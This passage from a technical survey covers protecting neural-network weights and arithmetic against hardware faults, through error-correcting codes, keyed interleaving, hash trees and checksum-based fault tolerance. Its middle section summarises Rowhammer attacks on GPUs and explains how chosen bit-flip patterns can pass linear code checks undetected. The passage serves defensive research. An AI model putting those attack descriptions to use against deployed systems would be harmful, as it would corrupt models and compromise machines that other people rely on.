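The 300-bit code can correct more errors than the 100-bit code and still fails far more often. When $p$ is below $t/n$, lengthening the code at the same fraction makes failure much rarer, because the share of wrong bits varies less from one long word to the next. Rahaman and colleagues express this as an upper bound, though a rather loose one:

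$$P(\text{failure})\le e^{-2n(t/n-p)^2}\qquad\text{for } p<t/n.$$

In experiments with 12% of the protected bits wrong, ResNet-50 scored 0.05% with a code that corrects four errors per codeword, 9.2% with one that corrects eight, and 77.3% with one that corrects twelve. With a longer code that corrects twenty errors per codeword, but a smaller fraction of its bits, it scored 75.7%.

The paper's calculated failure rates are less convincing. Its main code supposedly has 48 data bits and 88 check bits, 136 in total, yet it comes from shortening a code of only 127 bits. The measured accuracies are better evidence, although a real code of the same strength might need a different amount of storage.

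### Spreading a cluster over many codewords

The calculation with $t/n$ assumes independent errors. A cluster of errors can exceed what one codeword can correct while thousands of other codewords contain no errors. The usual remedy is interleaving, which assigns neighbouring weights to different codewords. SANAI does this with a shuffle that depends on the secret key.

If ten neighbouring weights each suffer one flip and the shuffle spreads them over 1,000 codewords, the chance that any two land in the same codeword is about 4%. The shuffle requires no extra check bits, but the decoder needs the key to work out which weights share a codeword. Because the shuffle moves whole weights, several flips within one weight stay in the same codeword. For example, a defective driver that scrambles 32 neighbouring bits affects four int8 weights. If those weights belong to four different codewords and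 SANAI protects four bits of each weight, no codeword receives more than four errors.

Rahaman and colleagues tested the shuffle on 500 flips that an attack algorithm had selected to do the most damage to ResNet-18, a small image classifier. They used a code that corrects four errors per codeword. When neighbouring weights shared codewords, 22 codewords had more than four errors, and one of them had 14. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a test with ten types of image, was 10.1%, about the same as guessing. With the keyed shuffle, the same flips caused no more than three errors in any codeword, and accuracy was 94.9%.

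### SANAI's results at high error rates

Against random errors, SANAI kept most image classifiers close to their original accuracy:

| Network and test | No errors | 6% of bits wrong | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.8% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| MaxViT-T, ImageNet | 88.1% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.6% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 62.9% | 62.0% | 53.2% |

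The abstract reports a loss of about one percentage point for error rates up to 12%, which understates the loss for the last two networks. Even so, 12% is a very high error rate, relevant to chips that run at reduced voltage to save energy but far above what an operator should see in healthy server memory.

These results assume no errors in the regions that hold the check bits, which in SANAI are the layers outside the protected set. ResNet-18's protected set was 19% of the weights, so if the other layers had no errors, a 12% error rate in the protected set means that about 2.3% of the whole model's bits were wrong. Clean check bits also make correction easier, because only the data part of each codeword can contain errors. When Rahaman and colleagues corrupted the other layers at the same rate, ResNet-18's accuracy at a 12% error rate fell to 89.3%, still far above the unprotected network's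 10.8%.

The language models were tested at error rates of up to 8%, so the 12% figure does not apply to them. When the check bits had no errors, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 7.72 to 7.74 at an 8% error rate. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, some of the check bits were in layers that also had errors, and the same model's score fell from 77.9% to 51.9% at a 6% error rate. A designer using this scheme would need to know whether faults on the actual hardware would affect the layers that hold the check bits.

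### Longer codes for high-bandwidth memory

A longer codeword also helps defend against clusters of flipped bits, since a cluster then takes up a smaller part of it. Long memory codes are usually Reed–Solomon codes, which treat a group of bits as one symbol, so a symbol with eight wrong bits counts as a single error.

Each wrong symbol leaves the decoder with two unknowns, its position and its correct value, and each check symbol provides one equation. With $r$ check symbols, a decoder can therefore handle $T$ errors at unknown positions and $E$ at known positions as long as

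$$2T+E\le r.$$

Locating an error takes as much redundancy as correcting it. It also takes a lot of circuitry in a long code, because the decoder must test every position. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* that a decoder for a 2 KB codeword would be 38.6 times as complex as one for 32 bytes at the same data rate.

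Their design, which *REACH* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2026) developed further, uses a short code to find damage and a long code to repair it. Each 32-byte chunk has six check bytes. These could correct three wrong bytes, but the decoder corrects at most two and rejects anything worse, so it can detect more of the errors it can't correct. The address of a rejected chunk is known, so the long code can treat its contents as missing and doesn't have to search for the errors.

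The long code covers 64 chunks and has 114 check symbols of two bytes each. Each chunk contains 16 symbols, so the code can rebuild seven missing chunks (7 × 16 = 112). If the code also had to locate the damage, the same check symbols would be enough for only three completely corrupted chunks.

Longer codes fail much less often. Xie and colleagues calculated that when bits flip independently at a rate of one in a thousand, a 32-byte code fails in about three of every 1,000 reads, while a 2 KB code with a similar share of check symbols fails in about three of every $10^{14}$. Both figures would change if the flips were clustered.

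Language models suit this arrangement because they read their weights constantly and seldom write them. Writing 32 bytes requires moving between 320 and 576 bytes to update the long code, and a rejected chunk triggers 71 further reads. Because of the check bits, 95 GB of memory holds about 71 GB of data. The design also needs changes inside the memory chips. Xie and colleagues evaluated it with simulations and circuit designs, so it has not been tested on real faults.

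### Approximate repair with RangeGuard

Ko and colleagues' RangeGuard uses only the 16 check bits per 256 data bits that GPU memory already has. It divides the possible values into a few ranges and protects only the number of the range that each value belongs to. It therefore cannot restore exact values, but it can handle much larger clusters of flipped bits.

One RangeGuard example divides bfloat16 values into four ranges using only the exponent: magnitudes below 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and 8 or more. When software writes a block, RangeGuard works out each value's range number, calculates Reed–Solomon check symbols from these numbers, and stores the check symbols with the original data. It does not store the range numbers, so on a read it works them out again from the data and runs the decoder. If a range number is wrong, the decoder recovers the right one and replaces the value with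 a standard value for that range.

A weight of 0.01 becomes about $3.4\times10^{36}$ when its top exponent bit flips, which moves it from the lowest range to the highest. The decoder detects this, restores the lowest range and substitutes that range's standard value, 0.5. The result is 50 times too large, but the error falls from about $3.4\times10^{36}$ to about 0.49.

If the second-highest exponent bit flips instead, the weight drops to almost zero and stays in the lowest range, so RangeGuard does nothing. The error is harmless for most weights, but RangeGuard would also miss a super weight reduced to zero, at least when it uses only four ranges. It can use 16 ranges for bfloat16 values, but then it can repair only one damaged 32-bit region per block instead of two.

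A failed memory driver typically produces a 32-bit cluster of errors, the size of a region that holds two bfloat16 weights. When Ko and colleagues simulated such faults, a conventional scheme modelled on HBM3 detected nearly all of them but repaired only 0.003%, whereas RangeGuard limited the damage whenever a single fault stayed within one region. With a mixture of single flips and clusters, RangeGuard kept Llama-3.1-8B near its normal accuracy up to an error rate of $10^{-7}$, about a thousand times the rate at which the unprotected model began to fail. An operator with a clean copy could use the fault's location to reload the exact weights later, so the substitute value might be needed only briefly.

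### Flips that somebody chooses

An attacker's bit flips need not follow the fault model. No linear code, including the Hamming, BCH and Reed–Solomon codes above, can detect a pattern of flips $e$ that is itself a codeword, because the syndrome $He$ is then zero and every check passes.

In the word of eight weights, four flips are enough to corrupt two weights without failing any check. A plain decoder misread flips in positions 39 and 46 as a single flip in position 9, so the columns of these three positions cancel. If an attacker flips all three and the 72nd bit, the total number of 1s also stays even. If the attacker leaves the 72nd bit alone, the controller treats that bit as the faulty one, flips it, and counts one corrected error. Anyone who knows the code can calculate such combinations in advance.

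Causing the flips is harder, but possible. Rapidly and repeatedly reading a row of memory can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. The attacker needs only permission to run a program on the same machine. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips in GPU memory, on an NVIDIA A6000, in an attack they named GPUHammer. A single flip cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Error correction stopped the attack but can slow a model by up to 10%.

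Three more GPU attacks in 2026 gained control of the whole computer by corrupting the tables that the GPU uses to find data in memory. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that two of them, GDDRHammer and GeForge, work only if a protective feature called the IOMMU is off, as it is by default on many machines. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which works even with the IOMMU on. All of these attacks produced few enough flips for SECDED to repair, and NVIDIA recommended switching SECDED on.

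GPUThor showed that bit flips in some GPUs can exceed what error correction can repair. Lin and colleagues found a more intensive method that caused up to 377,000 flips per gigabyte. With error correction off, their four GPUs showed 387 cases of two flips within 16 bytes and two cases of three. With error correction on, one A6000 reported 94 uncorrectable errors. In one further case, the decoder treated three flips as one, changed a fourth bit and recorded a successful correction.

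One silent error is little evidence of how often they occur, but it was enough for the researchers to take control of the machine. The detected errors were also dangerous because the decoder often changed further bits in the damaged data, leaving about five wrong bits on average. Programs could keep using that data for up to 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped them.

Lin and colleagues inferred that the hardware uses eight check bits for every 128 data bits. Eight check bits can provide full SECDED for at most 128 bits in total, including the check bits themselves, so either some pairs of flips go undetected or the real layout is different. Their attack caused no flips on the GPUs with HBM that they tried, nor on newer GPUs with the same type of memory as the A6000. They attacked address tables rather than weights, but a decoder miscorrects both in the same way.

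### Keyed checks and hash trees

A secret key can hide which weights share a codeword, so an attacker's chosen flips scatter across many codewords instead of overloading a few. Rahaman and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model that 26 well-chosen flips could ruin without protection. Against SANAI with a publicly known layout, an attacker needed about 600 errors to do the same damage. With a secret layout, SANAI repaired every attack the researchers tried, up to 1,300 errors. An attacker who obtains the key can overload codewords again, and the researchers do not claim a cryptographic guarantee.

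The key does not help with weights outside the protected set. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ten bit flips in a single layer reduced the MMLU score to 27%, close to guessing. Protecting 10% or 20% of the weights made no difference, because that layer was not included. Protecting 30% included the layer, and the score returned to 71%.

A keyed hash, which turns a block of data and a secret key into a short tag, can cover every bit. Any change to the block changes the tag unpredictably, so an attacker without the key has to guess the new tag. For a 64-bit tag, the chance of guessing correctly is about one in $1.8\times10^{19}$. However, a keyed hash can't be used to locate the changed bit, because bits don't make fixed contributions to the tag as they do to a syndrome. Those fixed contributions make it possible to locate an error from a syndrome, but they also let an attacker choose flips whose contributions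 cancel.

A hash tree can still identify the block that contains the flipped bit. Suppose the operator divides the 6.91-billion-weight model from the opening section into about 3.4 million blocks of 4 KB. The tree starts with one hash per block, and hashes are then combined in pairs, level by level, until a single hash remains after 22 levels. The operator keeps this top hash where an attacker cannot change it, and can use it to confirm that the rest of the saved tree is genuine.

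To look for a change, the operator builds a new tree from the weights in memory and compares it with the original from the top down. If the top hashes differ, at least one of the two hashes below must also differ, and following the differences down leads to every changed block. With 32-byte hashes, the tree takes about 1.6% as much space as the model. Building the new tree requires reading all the weights, so an operator would probably do this when loading the model and at intervals afterwards. A flip between two hash checks can affect every answer until the next check, whereas SECDED checks each word whenever the processor reads it.

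The hash tree cannot repair the block. To correct a single flip, software could try flipping each of the 32,768 bits in a 4 KB block until the hash matched, but two flips would mean more than 500 million combinations. Reloading the block from a clean copy is much simpler. Lin and colleagues list memory-integrity checks among the defences against their attack, along with stronger codes and monitoring for sudden rises in corrected errors. A hash tree could work alongside SECDED, with the code repairing ordinary single flips immediately and the tree detecting changes that the code misses.

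### Weights that were wrong before encoding

All of these methods compare the weights with an earlier version. An encoder calculates check bits from whatever weights it receives, so if training produced a bad weight, or somebody altered the file before encoding, the check bits match the bad weight and the syndrome is zero. If a stray flip later improved that weight, the decoder would still restore the bad value. A hash published by the model's developer can expose changes made after publication, but not a badly trained weight.

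## Locating a wrong value in a matrix multiplication

A memory code protects a weight only until the processor reads it. A defective multiplier can then turn correct weights into a wrong result, and there is no earlier copy of that result to compare it with, so a check on arithmetic needs a rule that every correct product obeys. Addition supplies such a rule and parity doesn't, as the opening section showed.

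### Checksums that survive multiplication

The standard method comes from Huang and Abraham's *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (1984). They thought Hamming codes and similar methods protected memories and communication lines well enough, and concentrated on processors. Because a faulty processor can get every bit of a number wrong, they added redundancy to whole numbers rather than to individual bits.

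Suppose $X$ holds the inputs for two tokens, one per row, and $W$ holds the weights of four neurons, one per column:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&-1&0\\1&0&2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Before multiplying, the software gives $W$ an extra column with the sum of each row (2 and 4), and gives $X$ an extra row with the sum of each column (4 and 3). It then multiplies the enlarged matrices:

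$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\\4&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&-1&0&2\\1&0&2&1&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&1&3&2&10\\7&3&-1&1&10\\11&4&2&3&20\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two rows and four columns contain the ordinary product. The last column contains its row sums and the last row its column sums, although the software never added up those entries. The row sums appear because $(XW)e=X(We)$, where $e$ is a column of ones. Summing each row of the product is the same calculation as multiplying $X$ by the row sums of $W$, done in a different order.

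The extra numbers are checksums. The software adds up each row and column of the finished product and subtracts the matching checksum. The difference, called the residual, is zero for a correct product. If the 3 in the top row comes out as 8, the residuals of the first row and the third column are both 5, and all the others are zero. The wrong entry is where that row and column cross, and subtracting 5 corrects it. The residuals depend only on the error, as a syndrome does.

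For square matrices with $n$ rows, the checksums require only about $2/n$ more multiplications, or 0.05% for $n=4{,}096$. Real programs lose more time than that because they must also read the data and add it up. Smith, van de Geijn and colleagues (2015), in *Towards ABFT for BLIS GEMM*, measured a slowdown of 10% to 15% on Intel processors. (ABFT stands for algorithm-based fault tolerance, Huang and Abraham's name for the method.)

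The crossing rule can fail when there is more than one error. Smith and colleagues point out that two errors in different rows and columns make two rows and two columns fail, and these cross at four entries, two of which are correct. If the errors are 5 and 7, each failing row can be matched to the column whose sum is off by the same amount. If both are 5, the residuals don't show which two entries are wrong. Smith and colleagues avoid the problem by recalculating every suspect entry. Four errors can go undetected. For example, adding 5 at two opposite corners of a rectangle and subtracting 5 at the other two leaves every row and column sum unchanged.

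This matters most when one processor calculates many entries. Huang and Abraham assumed that at most one processor was faulty at a time, but that it could produce any wrong values. They proved that if it calculates $2n$ or more entries of an $n\times n$ checksum matrix, some of those entries form a pattern in which errors can cancel. They therefore limited how many entries each processor calculates and chose the positions of those entries to avoid such patterns. They also had a different row of processors add up each row of results, so that a faulty processor would not check its own results.

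### Finding the position from a single row

A second checksum can replace the column checks. It multiplies each entry by its position (1, 2, 3 and so on) before adding. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) gives the derivation for one row.

In the example, the weighted sums of the two rows of $W$ are $2+2-3+0=1$ and $1+0+6+4=11$. The first token has inputs 1 and 2, so its plain checksum is $1\cdot2+2\cdot4=10$ and its weighted checksum is $1\cdot1+2\cdot11=23$. The correct results 4, 1, 3 and 2 match both, since $4+1+3+2=10$ and $4+2+9+8=23$.

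Now let the entry at position $j$ be wrong by $\delta$. The plain sum changes by $\delta$ and the weighted sum by $j\delta$. Calling the two residuals $D_1$ and $D_2$,

$$D_1=\delta,\qquad D_2=j\,\delta,\qquad \frac{D_2}{D_1}=j.$$

$D_1$ gives the size of the error and the ratio gives its position. The table applies this to the correct row and four damaged ones:

| Row | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | $D_2/D_1$ |
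|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 3, 2 (correct) | 0 | 0 | none |
| 4, 1, **8**, 2 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| **9**, 1, **8**, 2 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| **9**, 1, **5**, 2 | 7 | 11 | 1.57 |
| **9**, 1, **−2**, 2 | 0 | −10 | none |

When only the third entry is wrong, the method names position 3 and subtracts 5, which restores the row.

When positions 1 and 3 are both 5 too high, the ratio is 2, which is the position of a correct entry. The repair subtracts 10 there and produces 9, −9, 8, 2, which passes both checks. The same kind of miscorrection turned two flipped bits into three in the Hamming code.

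Errors of 5 and 2 give a ratio of 1.57. No entry has position 1.57, so the software can tell that more than one value is wrong. With errors of 5 and −5, the plain sum doesn't change, but the weighted sum does. Two unequal errors can still produce a whole number by chance. For example, an error of 6 at position 1 and an error of 3 at position 4 also give a ratio of 2. Equal errors are the more realistic danger, because one defective circuit can repeat the same mistake.

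Errors in the checksums are usually detectable too. If only the plain checksum is wrong, then $D_2=0$ and the ratio is 0, which isn't a position in the row.

*FT-CNN* (2020) applies the same idea to grids in convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. It checks three sums over the whole output: one unweighted, one weighted by row number and one weighted by column number. If a single block is faulty, dividing the error in each weighted sum by the error in the unweighted sum gives the block's row and column.

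Checksums can also locate a stored weight that has changed, provided they were calculated before the change. As the section on fault models showed, a wrong weight $w_{ij}$ disturbs the same neuron for every token, so every row's residuals locate the error at position $j$. Comparing the error sizes with the tokens' inputs can then identify $i$. If the software calculates the checksums from the damaged weights, the residuals are zero.

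### Why two checks are enough, and what they need

A Hamming code needs about $\log_2 n$ checks to tell $n$ positions apart because each check can only pass or fail. A real-number residual can take any value, so two exact residuals can identify the position of a wrong value in a row of any length.

Each check needs more digits as the row gets longer, although the number of checks stays the same. Distinguishing position 4,095 from 4,096 requires a ratio accurate to about one part in 8,000, but a bfloat16 number is accurate only to about one part in 256.

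Locating each wrong value takes two checks, as in the Reed–Solomon codes of the previous section, so locating two wrong values takes four sums, for example with weights $1$, $j$, $j^2$ and $j^3$. At position 4,096, $j^3$ is about 69 billion, which makes the accuracy problem far worse.

Networks that calculate with integers can avoid rounding error. Multiplying int8 numbers and adding the products in 32 bits involves no rounding, so the residuals are exact and the method can locate an error as small as 1. The weighted sum needs a wider register, though. Flipping the top bit of a 32-bit result changes it by $2^{31}$, which should change the weighted sum by $j\cdot2^{31}$. If the weighted sum also has only 32 bits, that change wraps round to either 0 or $2^{31}$, which shows only whether $j$ is even or odd.

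### What rounding does to the position

Floating-point results are rounded, so the residuals of a healthy row are not exactly zero. Let rounding contribute $\eta_1$ to the plain residual and $\eta_2$ to the weighted one:

$$D_1=\delta+\eta_1,\qquad D_2=j\,\delta+\eta_2.$$

Subtracting the true position from the ratio gives the position error:

$$\frac{D_2}{D_1}-j=\frac{j\delta+\eta_2-j\delta-j\eta_1}{\delta+\eta_1}=\frac{\eta_2-j\,\eta_1}{\delta+\eta_1}.$$

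The software rounds the ratio to the nearest whole number, so it finds the right entry only if the ratio is off by less than one half.

With $j=3$, $\eta_1=0.1$ and $\eta_2=-0.4$, a fault of size 5 gives a ratio of $14.6/5.1=2.86$, which rounds to 3. A fault of size 0.5 gives $1.1/0.6=1.83$, which rounds to 2. With an alarm threshold of 0.3, the check would detect both faults but place the smaller one at the wrong entry.

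Long rows make the gap between detecting and locating much wider. Suppose each of the $n$ entries has its own independent rounding error of typical size $\sigma$. These errors partly cancel in the plain sum, so $\eta_1$ is typically about $\sigma\sqrt n$. In the position error, each one is multiplied by its distance from the faulty entry:

$$\eta_2-j\,\eta_1=\sum_k (k-j)\,\varepsilon_k,\qquad \text{typical size }\ \sigma\sqrt{\sum_k (k-j)^2}.$$

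This is about $0.29\,\sigma n\sqrt n$ if the fault is in the middle of the row, and twice that if it is at either end. At the same level of confidence, the smallest fault that can be located is therefore between $0.58n$ and $1.15n$ times as large as the smallest that can be detected. This ratio depends on the number of outputs in the row, not the number of inputs to each neuron.

| Entries covered by one pair of checks | Extra multiplications | How much larger a fault must be to locate than to detect |
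|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 9 to 18 times |
| 32 | 6.25% | 18 to 36 times |
| 256 | 0.8% | 150 to 290 times |
| 4,096 | 0.05% | 2,400 to 4,700 times |

The real-number version differs most from Hamming's in that the operator can detect a wide range of faults without being able to locate them. In Hamming's version, a parity check that detects a flipped bit helps locate it as much as any other check does.

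Very large faults can also make the ratio useless. A flipped top exponent bit can produce a value such as the $3.4\times10^{36}$ in the earlier example. Multiplying that by any position above about 100 gives a product too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so $D_2$ becomes infinite. A value that large is easy to find by looking through the row, but subtracting $D_1$ from it would not recover the original, because 32-bit numbers near $10^{36}$ are about $10^{29}$ apart. Smith and colleagues give this loss of digits as one of their reasons for recalculating entries instead of correcting them.

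### Shorter blocks and crossing checks

Judging by the table, it should help to divide a long row into blocks, each with its own pair of checks. Huang and Abraham already partitioned large matrices so that the checks could handle a separate error in each block.

Checking results in blocks also helps locate a defective GPU lane. The defective lane in the section on fault models corrupted every 32nd result, 128 in all, which is far too many errors for a single pair of checks. If each block holds 32 neighbouring results, it contains only one error, always at position 5. Rounding may change the computed position in a few blocks, but if most of the 128 blocks give position 5, that is strong evidence that lane 5 is defective.

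*Algorithm-Based Fault Location and Recovery for Matrix Computations on Multiprocessor Systems* (Roy-Chowdhury and Banerjee, 1996) assumes a more severe fault, in which a faulty processor can corrupt all the data it holds. Its method locates the processor rather than the wrong values. It uses system-level diagnosis, a theory for identifying faulty units from the results of tests that units run on one another.

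Row and column checks are another way to avoid the rounding problem. They use only plain sums, so a fault large enough to be detected by both a row check and a column check is large enough to locate. However, $X$ must have several rows. When a language model writes a reply for one user, it processes one new token at a time, so $X$ has a single row and its column checksums are a copy of that row. Multiplying the copy by $W$ repeats the whole calculation. Servers that process many users' requests together have more rows.

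### How large a residual should raise the alarm

A threshold has to lie above the rounding errors of healthy hardware and below the faults that matter. Smith and colleagues take theirs from a worst-case bound, raising an alarm when a residual exceeds

$$k\,u\,\|X\|\,\|W\|,$$

where $k$ is the number of inputs to each neuron, $u$ is the relative error of one rounding, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest row sum of a matrix after dropping all minus signs.

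The bound behind this formula holds only if $ku$ is at most 0.01. For $k=4{,}096$, $ku$ is about 0.0005 in 32-bit floating point (float32), but 4 in float16 and 32 in bfloat16. The formula therefore fails in the formats that language models mostly use.

It is also very loose where it does hold. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of normally distributed random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, the float32 threshold is more than 5,000, while a typical entry of the product is about 64, so the check could miss an error fifty times the size of a typical entry.

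Gao and colleagues replaced the worst case with an estimate of what rounding is likely to do. When the numbers in both matrices average roughly zero, their threshold for one row with $n$ outputs reduces to

$$T\approx 2.5\,e_{\max}\,\sqrt n\;\sigma_x\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\sigma_i^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_x$ is the spread of the token's inputs and $\sigma_i$ that of the $i$-th row of weights. The operator measures $e_{\max}$, the largest relative rounding difference, once for each type of hardware. To save time, the method doesn't calculate the spreads exactly. It uses the fact that a set of numbers with a given mean, minimum and maximum satisfies

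$$\sigma^2\le(\max-\text{mean})(\text{mean}-\min).$$

The method raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials of each setting. Its thresholds were 7 to 20 times the actual rounding differences in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and 48 to 158 times in bfloat16. With A-ABFT, an earlier statistical method, the bfloat16 thresholds were 300 to 4,233 times the actual differences. On Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the protected multiplication took about 12% longer on average.

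Even the improved threshold is large. For 2,048 × 2,048 matrices of random numbers between 0 and 1, the two versions of a row sum differed by about 56, while the threshold was 8,860. A typical entry of that product is 512, so an error in one entry would have to be about 17 times the entry's value to exceed the threshold.

Most of this insensitivity comes from checking after the result has been rounded. AI chips usually add up bfloat16 products in 32 bits and round only the final result. Gao and colleagues show that a check before that rounding can use a threshold about a thousand times lower. The formula for the position error implies that such a check could also locate faults about a thousand times smaller. However, it requires rewriting the multiplication routine, because ordinary software has access only to the rounded results.

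### A calibrated check in bfloat16

*Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) measured row residuals directly on healthy hardware. Khosla ran 20,000 products of 4,096 × 4,096 random matrices on one NVIDIA T4 GPU, which gave about 80 million residuals, and extrapolated from the largest ones to a threshold that should give one false alarm per million products. A language model performs a few hundred matrix multiplications per token, so even this threshold would give a false alarm every few thousand tokens.

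Khosla then flipped bits in finished products, in 200 trials for each kind of bit:

| Single flip in | Caught, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Upper four exponent bits | 166 |
| Lower four exponent bits | 138 |
| Sign bit | 156 |
| Upper four mantissa bits | 10 |
| Lower three mantissa bits | 0 |

The check caught 304 of 400 exponent flips (76%), short of the 90% target Khosla set before collecting any data. It caught none of the 600 errors in low mantissa bits, including those that flipped two or four bits at once.

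Most of these results can be explained by comparing the size of the error with the detection threshold. In this test, the threshold corresponds to an error of about 13, and a typical entry of the product is about 21. Flipping the sign changes an entry by twice its value, so the check should detect it in entries above about 6.5, which are about three quarters of them. Flipping a low mantissa bit changes an entry by at most 3%. The top exponent bit is 1 in every entry above 2, and flipping it reduces the entry almost to zero. The row sum then changes only by about the entry's own value, and the check misses about 40% of these flips.

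This also seems to explain why Khosla's figures disagree with those of Gao and colleagues, who report catching every flip in the top four exponent bits. Gao and colleagues describe flipping bits in both directions, but their results table has gaps at exactly the two exponent bits that are always 1 in one of the test products, which suggests that it covers only flips from 0 to 1. Those flips make a number larger, often hugely, while Khosla's figures also include flips that make it smaller.

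Khosla's threshold and the table of block sizes together imply that an error of 13 is enough to raise an alarm, but that identifying the wrong entry among 4,096 would take an error of roughly 30,000 to 60,000. With blocks of 32, the software could detect an error of about 1.2 and locate one of about 20 to 40, which is the size of an ordinary entry. These are estimates from the rounding model above, as Khosla tested only detection.

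In an early version of the work, Khosla added the residuals of all 4,096 rows into a single number, and this check missed every sign and mantissa flip in 1,800 trials. Checking each row separately caught about three quarters of the single sign flips under the same conditions.

The other correction concerns residuals that are not finite numbers, which some exponent flips produce. Khosla's program checked only whether a residual was greater than the threshold, and for these residuals the comparison returned false. The program therefore counted the largest errors as undetected, which lowered the measured detection rate by up to 14 percentage points in some groups of trials. A detector must test for non-finite values explicitly, and one that also locates faults should do so before dividing $D_2$ by $D_1$.

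The check caught between 73% and 81% of sign flips at every number of inputs per neuron from 512 to 8,192, with no trend, although Khosla had expected faults to become harder to see as that number grew. The results and their rounding errors grow at the same rate as inputs are added, so their ratio stays the same.

### Checks for attention and for tolerable errors

Attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others, consists of two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function called softmax between them. Softmax doesn't preserve plain sums, so most schemes check the two multiplications separately or add a check for softmax.

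*FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses eight interleaved pairs of checksums. The first pair covers entries 1, 9, 17 and so on, the second covers 2, 10, 18 and so on. The method can locate up to eight errors in one row of the matrix, as long as no two of them lie a multiple of eight entries apart. In tests with random bit flips at a rate of $10^{-7}$, the interleaved version covered 92.5% of errors, compared with 48% for a single pair. The average slowdown was 13.9%. A detection threshold of 0.48 worked best. Below 0.4, rounding triggered false alarms, and above 0.5, the check missed real errors.

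They chose a spacing of eight because one GPU thread holds all the entries in such a group and can add them quickly, without communicating with other threads. However, the GPU faults simulated by Tung and colleagues often repeated every 16 addresses. If the same spacing appears along a row of the product, all the errors from one defective circuit fall into the same group, where a single pair of checks can't separate them. Grouping neighbouring entries would work better for that kind of fault.

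*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) describes a simpler scheme that detects errors but doesn't locate them. The scheme calculates one checksum for the entire attention operation, including softmax. It detected 97% to 99% of single bit flips in simulations of a special-purpose chip, with false positives in 0.6% to 2.7% of trials. An operator would learn only that some value in the attention step was wrong, and would have to repeat the step.

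Other designers set the threshold by what the model can tolerate. Khosla describes a 2025 method by Tong Xie and colleagues (a different group from the memory researchers in the previous section) that allows errors until they raise perplexity by 0.3 or lower accuracy by 0.5%. It accounts for both the size and frequency of errors. Some parts of a model need stricter limits, particularly those followed by a step that rescales values using their average and spread, since one huge error distorts both. The method works on integer arithmetic, where residuals are exactly zero without a fault, so the threshold is there to avoid unnecessary repairs and doesn't need to allow for rounding.

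### Fifteen defective computers

All the detection rates so far come from faults that researchers injected. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 server nodes that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy node and trained the same language model on both. The software performed every operation in a fixed order, and healthy nodes always agreed to the last bit, so any difference on a defective node came from a hardware error.

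To measure errors where they arose, they compared the results after each attention step and each feed-forward step (the layers of ordinary neurons between attention steps). They then overwrote the defective node's values with the healthy ones, so that mistakes could not build up. Three of the 15 nodes made no errors at all under these conditions. The others varied enormously:

| Node | Share of attention outputs that were wrong | Worst average relative error among them |
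|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.9% | 318 times the correct value |
| 10 | 0.48% | 1,120 times |
| 9 | 0.0011% | 119 times |
| 14 | about 1 in 15 billion | 1.12 times |

The errors were also uneven over time. Nodes 7 and 14 computed correctly for most of the run, with occasional bursts of errors. Nodes 10 and 11 were at their worst in the first few steps, perhaps because starting a run puts a heavier load on the machine. In another experiment, node 13 matched its healthy partner for about 450 training steps and then began to drift from it, so a short test could easily miss a fault like that.

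The damage to training was hard to see. The errors changed the gradient, the quantity used to adjust the weights, by at most 5.1% of its size. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the usual measure of progress looked identical on defective and healthy nodes, although the weights gradually diverged. During further training of an existing model, node 6 failed suddenly near the end of one task, and the finished model answered none of the test questions correctly.

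Ma and colleagues then tested whether checksums could find these errors. They added checks to the multiplications in all linear layers of a smaller model, using the worst-case threshold from Smith and colleagues. They ran the test in float32 because the same checks had raised false alarms on healthy nodes in bfloat16. The checks regularly raised alarms on node 14 but flagged "little to no errors" on the other defective nodes.

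The researchers offer three explanations. First, the errors may have been too few and too small to exceed the threshold. For node 10, they estimate that even if all the wrong values fell in one row, its sum would change by a factor of about five, which is unlikely to be enough. Second, the checks add work that leaves the processors less busy, and these defects seem to appear mainly under heavy load. Node 14's behavior supports this. It rarely made errors when the researchers compared results after every step of the calculation, but its gradients were wrong at every training step when they interrupted it less often. Third, the errors may arise outside matrix multiplication, which is all the checks cover.

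The change of number format may be a fourth reason. Float32 and bfloat16 calculations can use different circuits, so a defect that affects one may not affect the other. This would fit the behaviour of node 14, which was among the least faulty nodes in the bfloat16 comparison but the only one that regularly triggered the float32 checks. Ma and colleagues do not report how many values were wrong during the checksum test, so we cannot tell whether the checks missed errors or no errors occurred.

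The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on checksums with a worst-case threshold, but weaker evidence against checksums in general. A threshold like Gao's or Khosla's, applied to blocks before the final rounding, would detect far smaller errors. Someone would need to test it on defective machines like these to find out how much of the problem remains.

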